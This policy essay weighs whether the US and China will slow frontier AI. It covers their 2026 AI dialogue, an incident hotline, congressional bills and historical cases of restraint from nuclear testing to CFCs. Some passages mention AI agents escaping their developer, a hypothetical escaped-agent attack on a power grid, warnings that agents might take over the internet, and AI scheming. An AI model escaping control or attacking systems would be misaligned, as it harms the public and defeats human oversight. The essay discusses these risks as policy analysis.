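| 24 September | Xi, at the White House | Both countries have a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control" |
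| After the summit | Wang Yi, China's foreign minister | The two leaders agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to prevent misuse together |
| 19 November | Xi, in Shenzhen | The two countries should coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI |
| After the Shenzhen meeting | Trump | Both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |

The September remarks by Trump and Xi come from Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Wang's remarks come from The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Xi's November remark comes from *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

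Only Trump said that China wanted to leave things as they were. Xi and Wang talked about control, coordination and misuse, but in these remarks neither offered to slow Chinese development or asked the United States to slow down. Their remarks are consistent with a government that favours pacing or one that plans to race while sounding responsible.

Trump is also an unreliable guide to Xi's opinions. After the September talks, he wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and China's official list of results still used the term "AI".

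In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai, and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves. China is behind, so shared technology and common standards would help it catch up, and joining such an organisation would not oblige it to slow down. The offer could still be sincere, since a country that is behind can want both access to the technology and protection from a disaster caused by the leader. But it would be stronger evidence of restraint if China had offered to give something up.

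Chinese companies have shown little sign of stopping. In September ChinaTalk asked whether China would slow down too, and described two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, as "turning the crank". Chinese chip purchases are harder to interpret. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under an American licence, but Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it and attributed this to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

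A country racing as fast as it could would presumably buy every good chip on offer, even while developing its own. China may therefore care more about not depending on the United States than about reaching advanced AI a few months sooner. But Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict that too, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

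These rules are the clearest recent example of the American government preferring to slow its rival rather than itself. A longer lead would let the United States slow down later with less risk of falling behind, which is partly why Amodei supports export controls, but the administration has not said it would ever use the lead that way. If it never does, the rules make China more hostile without improving safety.

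### A hotline for AI incidents

During the September visit, the two governments agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Each published its own version of what they had agreed.

The United States and China "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). They would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House document's lines on AI.

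The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It is almost identical, except that it uses the term AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The close match has some value after so many conflicting accounts of what the leaders think. But as An ninh Thủ đô pointed out, neither government explained what counts as an incident, which officials would use the channel or how it would work. Bessent had suggested the system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, only the weekend before. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and that they had spent most of that time discussing its name.

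A hotline could keep an AI accident from starting a conflict between countries. Suppose an American company's agents escaped, as OpenAI's did, and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a working hotline, the United States could tell them within hours what had happened and help stop the agents. Neither country would have to slow its research to do this, which probably explains why they could agree so quickly.

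The leaders reached another understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time about weapons. Describing it, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI to choose targets for a drone in a battle that a human had started. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

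Asked how the United States could limit military AI and still win the race, Bessent replied that the two things were "very different" and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That fairly describes everything the two governments agreed on in 2026, since none of it changes their positions in the race. A common limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each country would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

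### Voters and Congress

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety rules. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question did not mention China, and some of the 80% might have answered differently if the first option had included a risk of losing to a rival country, which is how Trump and Bessent describe the choice.

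People can also support safety rules without thinking they are urgent. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey, 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to have made the public more concerned. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk in September that many journalists had found years of talk about extinction speculative, and that a real attack on a company changed their minds. News of the attack also reached people who were already angry about data centres. Sun thinks that most Americans now see AI companies as reckless and want the government to regulate them, but that few would rank AI among their top five issues. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the public cared much about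 the incident, and nobody had figures to settle the question.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterm elections. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. That may matter more to politicians than the polls do. A member of Congress who expects few people to vote on AI can still fear an industry that spends heavily against its critics, and the results gave members less reason to fear it.

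By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
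| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

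The power to block a dangerous model would go far beyond the Accord, because companies could no longer choose whether to comply. But companies might still use a blocked model in-house, and of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly control the pace of development.

So far, public concern has changed what American leaders say more than what they do. In September, when anxiety about the break-in was at its height, Trump wanted to leave AI as it was and asked the industry to police itself. In November, after his party's defeat, he said he wanted moderate regulations. The election, his talks with Xi or reports of AI-assisted hacking may have prompted the change. Between those statements, he did nothing to slow any American developer. The binding measures of 2026 were the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which came before the break-in, and the new restrictions on China's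 access to chips, which nobody demanded out of fear of losing control of AI.

Policy may take longer to change than statements do. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will be able to hold hearings and pass bills, but overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on the new Congress's first day, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in July 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

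## Historical cases in which leaders held back

Governments, scientists and companies have given up or delayed powerful technologies before. A past case says something about AI only if it passes four tests:

1. The technology offered a real prize.
2. The decision-maker could have pursued it.
3. Holding back cost something.
4. Safety or the common good was among the reasons.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a similar definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A decision to hold back on AI does not have to meet that last condition, since a catastrophe could also kill the people who caused it. Most of the well-known cases do worst on the third test, because the decision-maker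 gave up less than it seems.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not. It limited research to defence, such as immunisation, and required the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons. None of this depended on the Soviet Union doing the same.

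The United States could clearly have continued its biological weapons programme. Its secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that the stockpile included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. It also reports that in 1964 a retired general who had run the programme claimed that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe.

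When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States already had nuclear weapons, which could do as much damage more quickly and predictably. He kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed, but he kept no biological weapons for retaliation and relied on nuclear weapons instead. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

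Government experts also doubted that biological weapons were worth having. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies that found the weapons risky and of limited use. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Wampler's documents show that the country's most senior military officers had thought only one toxin in the American programme was worth further research.

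Renouncing biological weapons may have protected America's lead. Issues in Science and Technology calls it plausible that military planners feared biological weapons would give hostile developing countries a "poor man's atomic bomb." A nuclear superpower benefits if poorer countries regard this cheap alternative to nuclear weapons as unthinkable. The leading AI developers have no such reason to give up frontier AI, because it is the source of their advantage.

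Safety was one of several motives. Nixon said when he announced the decision that he believed it would sharply reduce the chance that any nation would ever use these weapons. He also wanted to quiet public criticism, which the Vietnam War had made worse, and the next day he had Kissinger tell White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much. Fear of a worldwide plague is a poor explanation, since none of the American agents spread from person to person. A 1968 accident in which a weapons test in Utah killed 3,000 sheep also explains little, because the test involved nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept chemical weapons.

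The renunciation largely held. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) broke Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax, as a Senate investigation revealed in 1975. Soviet officials suspected that the United States had never really stopped, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The United States fell behind in biological weapons but lost very little as a result, which is the best evidence that Nixon had not given up much.

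### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Nuclear tests were much harder to do without. Computers in the 1950s could not simulate an explosion well enough to replace them, and designers needed tests to make warheads lighter, more powerful and easier to fit on missiles. The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is therefore better evidence of whether rivals will give up something they both want.

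Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout, which frightened the public. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories, the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky recalled big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England. He also thought the Soviet Union had pushed for a permanent test ban in 1957 without really wanting one, because it knew the United States would refuse.

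On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. The offer gave up little, since the Soviets had finished their largest series of tests days before. The Americans went ahead with a large series of their own. In August, experts from both sides agreed that a system to detect tests was feasible, and President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a treaty began. His science advisers had told him that spring that a halt would favour the United States, which had better warheads. The Americans and the Soviets then hurried to test as much as they could before the talks opened on 31 October.

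The moratorium held for nearly three years, under two American presidents, without a treaty or inspectors. Each side could detect large explosions in the air from a distance. Small underground explosions were harder to detect, and new American data soon suggested that they would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory because, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it feared inspectors might discover how far it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver. A country that is behind may refuse inspections for this reason even if it does not intend to cheat.

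*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how pressure to resume testing grew on both sides. Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again from the start of 1960 but did not order any tests. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb that February. John F. Kennedy, who took office in 1961, promised to try every diplomatic route to a treaty before resuming underground tests. That July, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would restart. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would help the United States more than the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev overruled him.

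Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. But the Soviet Union had secretly prepared to end the moratorium. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, while the United States managed only a few small ones underground. The United States did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of more than seven months.

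| Year | American nuclear tests | Soviet nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Between 1958 and 1962 the United States averaged about 37 nuclear tests a year, more than in 1957. The Soviet Union averaged about 34, more than twice its 1957 total. They might have tested even more without the testing moratorium, but much of the testing it stopped seems to have moved to the months before and after it. A pause in AI training with a known start date could similarly tempt developers to rush training before it begins.

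Fallout from the new tests revived public pressure, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They continued to test underground. The treaty ended most of the harm that voters worried about but let the competition to design better warheads continue.

The moratorium passes all four tests more convincingly than Nixon's decision. The United States had the most to lose from Soviet cheating, because it was ahead, and it stopped even though it could not detect every violation. Still, its leaders had reason to think that a halt would preserve their lead. CNA notes that both governments also wanted to win over world opinion, which gave each a reason not to resume testing first, but Khrushchev eventually did so anyway.

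### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to America's *tactical* nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would destroy all of its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It also took its bombers off alert. Crews taxied their planes away from the alert area the next morning (Koch 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). By that evening, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

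Bush acted first, without negotiating, and challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps, an approach that Koch (2018) calls "unilateral-reciprocal". The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was cautious at first, but eight days later he answered in full. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of tactical missiles, took Soviet bombers off alert and suspended nuclear tests for a year. By comparison, the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed that July. According to Koch, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period.

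Gorbachev could agree quickly because Bush was offering much of what Gorbachev had asked for. National Security Archive (2016) found in declassified documents that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. By 1991 the United States also had little use for its short-range nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* noted at the time that advanced conventional explosives could do almost everything these weapons had been built to do. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, so nuclear shells fired from West Germany would have landed in countries that were no longer enemies. Bush kept nuclear bombs in Europe, and he kept enough long-range missiles to destroy the Soviet Union.

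But the benefit was large and urgent. In August 1991 hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials worried about who would control the thousands of nuclear shells scattered across the western Soviet Union. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Soviet officials had similar fears about weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush's restraint was valuable mainly because it helped Gorbachev bring dangerous weapons under control. In terms of the break-even rule, it raised *r*, the chance of a good outcome on the rival's side.

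Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were political rather than legal, and that neither country could verify them. This mattered less than it would in an even race, because an unverified promise is fairly safe to accept when the other side wants to keep it anyway and breaking it would not change the outcome. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's remark that the arms race was running in reverse. At the time, one of the two competitors, the Soviet Union, was close to collapse, and it ceased to exist in December.

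### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Competing scientists have also voluntarily paused their own research. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. These experiments would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes from tumour viruses. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and the researchers could not rule out that an altered strain would escape and spread. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments with a monkey tumour virus.

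The request was not legally binding, but no one is known to have broken the pause. The field was small, most of its members depended on a few public funders, and a scientist who ignored the letter would have struggled to publish the results. The people asking for restraint were among those best placed to do the experiments. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a basic method for recombining DNA the year before.

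In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to restart the experiments that had been paused. They agreed to resume most of them with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier work, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out a few kinds of experiment, including some with highly dangerous organisms. The US National Institutes of Health made these principles binding on its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

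The scientists were competing for credit, which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. But they all stopped together, so nobody fell behind, and the pause lasted only seven months. Very little money was at stake. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, in November 1974. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its first drug, human insulin, did not go on sale until 1982. If the letter had come ten years later, its signatories would have had to persuade investors as well as each other.

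The scientists could also end their pause by building better laboratories and breeding weaker bacteria. A pause in AI development until researchers had solved scheming would have no obvious end date, so competitors would find it harder to accept.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont had much more money at stake than the biologists did. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the world's largest producer, called the theory unproven, but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Like an AI company with a safety framework, DuPont would itself judge when the condition had been met.

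The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could easily use other gases. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, once further American limits seemed unlikely, and joined other companies in campaigning against such limits. The most promising substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs. If DuPont alone had switched, many customers would have bought CFCs from its rivals, and the switch would have done little to protect the ozone layer.

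British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFC production, before researchers had established what caused the hole. It had commercial reasons to do so. A limit would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont could develop more easily than most of its competitors. DuPont also feared that the United States might otherwise restrict only American producers, and an international limit would bind European ones too. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the main CFCs by half.

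DuPont still refused to give up CFCs altogether. Three senators had reminded the company of its old promise, and on 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told them that the evidence did not justify doing so. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

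The timing of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs suggests that the evidence mattered, because the Montreal Protocol did not require a complete phase-out. But keeping its promise had become cheap by then, because DuPont allowed itself about ten years to finish the phase-out, CFCs made up only around 2% of its sales, and it expected to sell the replacements. AI company leaders who ask for a common rule may likewise hope to profit from it, which would be a reason to check the rule's details but not to reject it. A closer equivalent of DuPont's substitutes would be AI that does the same work without the danger. AI companies do not yet know how to build that, whereas DuPont knew what its substitutes were and needed a market for them.

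### Valuable technologies that few people pursued

Famous cases may give a misleading idea of how common restraint is, because the weapons that states built are far better known than those they cancelled. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that countries and companies have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some whose development seemed inevitable at the time.

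In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that the economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people commonly think. Her examples of technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace is particularly struck by the genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive. Hardly any country pursues it, and countries have held back without needing an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes there.

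Grace also points out that much weaker obstacles can delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. The delay counts against the idea that somebody will always develop a valuable technology as soon as it becomes possible, although it is not a case of restraint, since nobody was trying to be careful.

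Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases in more depth. The estimates in this table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (here, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
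| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, national politics and memorable accidents |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines (deliberately infecting volunteers) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

These numbers are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that avoiding nuclear power costs some countries tens of billions of dollars a year, and says only that faster vaccine trials could have saved "billions or trillions".

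A more serious problem is that a technology can be worth trillions to the world but much less to whoever develops it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not about to disappear. AI Impacts therefore can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusions. Grace has a similar doubt about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, noting in her list that they may not be useful. Nixon's case supports this doubt, at least for biological weapons.

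AI is probably more tempting than most of the technologies on these lists because AI companies can charge for what they build. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The technologies also differ in how much harm one violation can do. A country that stops nine out of ten planned nuclear plants avoids most of the danger from them, but stopping nine out of ten AI developers might achieve far less if one powerful system could cause a global catastrophe.

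More encouragingly, AI Impacts found that social norms were a powerful source of restraint, especially when regulation backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its survival, a much heavier penalty than a fine. But a norm that depends on a few respected people can break down quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

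Rules against using a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction around 1970, which gave the industry fewer chances to learn. It is less clear that this would happen with AI, because developers can keep using an unreleased model in-house.

### What made holding back possible

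In each of the five main cases, at least one of four conditions made restraint easier: leaders had a substitute for what they gave up, they had a lead that holding back would not endanger, a rival also held back, or people could see the harm.

| Case | Substitute | Secure lead | Rivals also held back | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear weapons | Yes, because nuclear weapons deterred attack | No | Little |
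| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | None | For the United States, as long as the halt lasted | Yes, until 1961 | Fallout |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Conventional explosives | Yes | Yes | Feared loss of control |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Weakened bacteria, after the pause | No | Yes | None |
| CFCs, 1986–1988 | More expensive chemicals | DuPont was ahead in substitutes | Yes, under a treaty | Damage to the ozone layer |

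A substitute that required little sacrifice seems to have been the most reliable of these conditions. With such substitutes, the United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, and the world has largely stopped producing CFCs. Both sides in the test moratorium still wanted to test, and it collapsed in less than three years. The biologists held back before any harm was visible, probably because the people competing also understood the danger and could stop the work. In AI, many of those who understand the danger work for companies whose investors and customers expect new models.

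The comparison is biased because the table includes only cases in which somebody held back. Leaders may have faced the same conditions elsewhere and gone ahead anyway. The table also contains no clear example of a leader who accepted a serious chance of losing an important race. Eisenhower and Kennedy came closest. They refrained from nuclear tests when they could not be sure that the Soviet Union was doing the same, but they did so from a position of strength.

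## Historical cases in which leaders went ahead

Other leaders have gone ahead when their lead was at least as secure as Eisenhower's. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, continued after its only rival had dropped out.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic bomb project at first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had largely given up hope of building a bomb by the end of 1942 and never set up a large industrial programme. The Allies were not sure of this until more than two years later.

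| Date | What the Allies knew or did |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense |
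| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led the search of captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon |
| May 1945 | Germany surrendered |
| July 1945 | The United States tested the first atomic bomb |

Groves had a good reason to continue in 1944. Intelligence officers who found no sign of a German bomb could have missed it, and such a bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one was a reason to go on. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered, but by then the target was Japan, which had no serious bomb programme but was still fighting. Many officials expected an invasion of Japan to kill huge numbers of people.

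Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (Rotblat, 1989), he explained that he could also see how much money and labour the bomb required, and doubted that Germany could match it while fighting a war. He kept working in case the Germans found a short cut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is thought to be the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

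*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues had for staying on the bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to postpone any debate about its use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this four decades later and was guessing at other people's motives, but he was also hard on himself, admitting he might do the same again.

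His colleagues never had to answer his argument, because security officials forbade him to tell them why he was leaving. The officials had compiled a file accusing him of spying, and they insisted on his silence even though they admitted the file was worthless. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. In the summer of 1945, some of the project's scientists in Chicago petitioned the government to warn Japan or demonstrate the bomb before using it, but they did not ask it to stop building the bomb.

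A developer that joins an AI race only because it fears a rival could likewise find other reasons to continue if the rival drops out. By then the developer would have staff, investors and customers who wanted the project to succeed.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American officials. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, also called the "Super", which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. They expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

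The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed such an effort, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

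Six of the committee's members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that building one would not deter the Soviets from building their own. They argued that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer had trouble explaining how firm this position was. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said that the committee's opposition could not be permanent, but he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

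The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, favoured something closer to conditional restraint. In a minority annex they called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

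The commission's five members also disagreed, as its chairman, David Lilienthal, explained to President Truman in a memorandum that November (Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. By 25 November, according to a PBS chronology, Strauss was urging Truman to give the bomb the highest priority.

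US military chiefs told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. According to a State Department official's later account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he replied that he had no choice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

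Truman did not ask the Soviet Union whether it would also hold back from building the hydrogen bomb, although Fermi and Rabi, who hated the weapon, and Dean and Strauss, who were willing to build it, had all suggested approaching the Soviets in some way. He formally ordered only a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible. His advisers recognised that this might prejudge later decisions, according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The scientists had already explained that it would, because nobody could show that the bomb worked without building and testing one.

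The case for restraint lost mainly because it didn't address Truman's main fear. The scientists' best argument was that the United States would be safe without a hydrogen bomb, but Truman seems to have asked only whether the Soviet Union could get one, and the scientists had conceded that it might. Members of Congress were also pressing for the bomb, and the commission expected the secret debate to become public soon.

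### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

Soviet records now make it possible to judge what American restraint might have achieved. Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb by 1945, and the government ordered official work on it in June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied American designs. But Goncharov reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that after the physicists recommended further work in June 1949, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project, made no new administrative decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov (1996) reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and that on 26 February the government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb.

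The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme, but Beria had been busy with the first atomic test and might have turned to the hydrogen bomb anyway. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian sees a strong Soviet tendency to copy whatever the Americans had. He once believed that an early American approach to Stalin about the atomic bomb could have led to cooperation, but after his research he came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case.

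Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked how much the United States would have lost if it had held back on the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had not. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and would have started a crash programme after the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953.

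| | First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test of a true hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most likely outcome if the United States had held back | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

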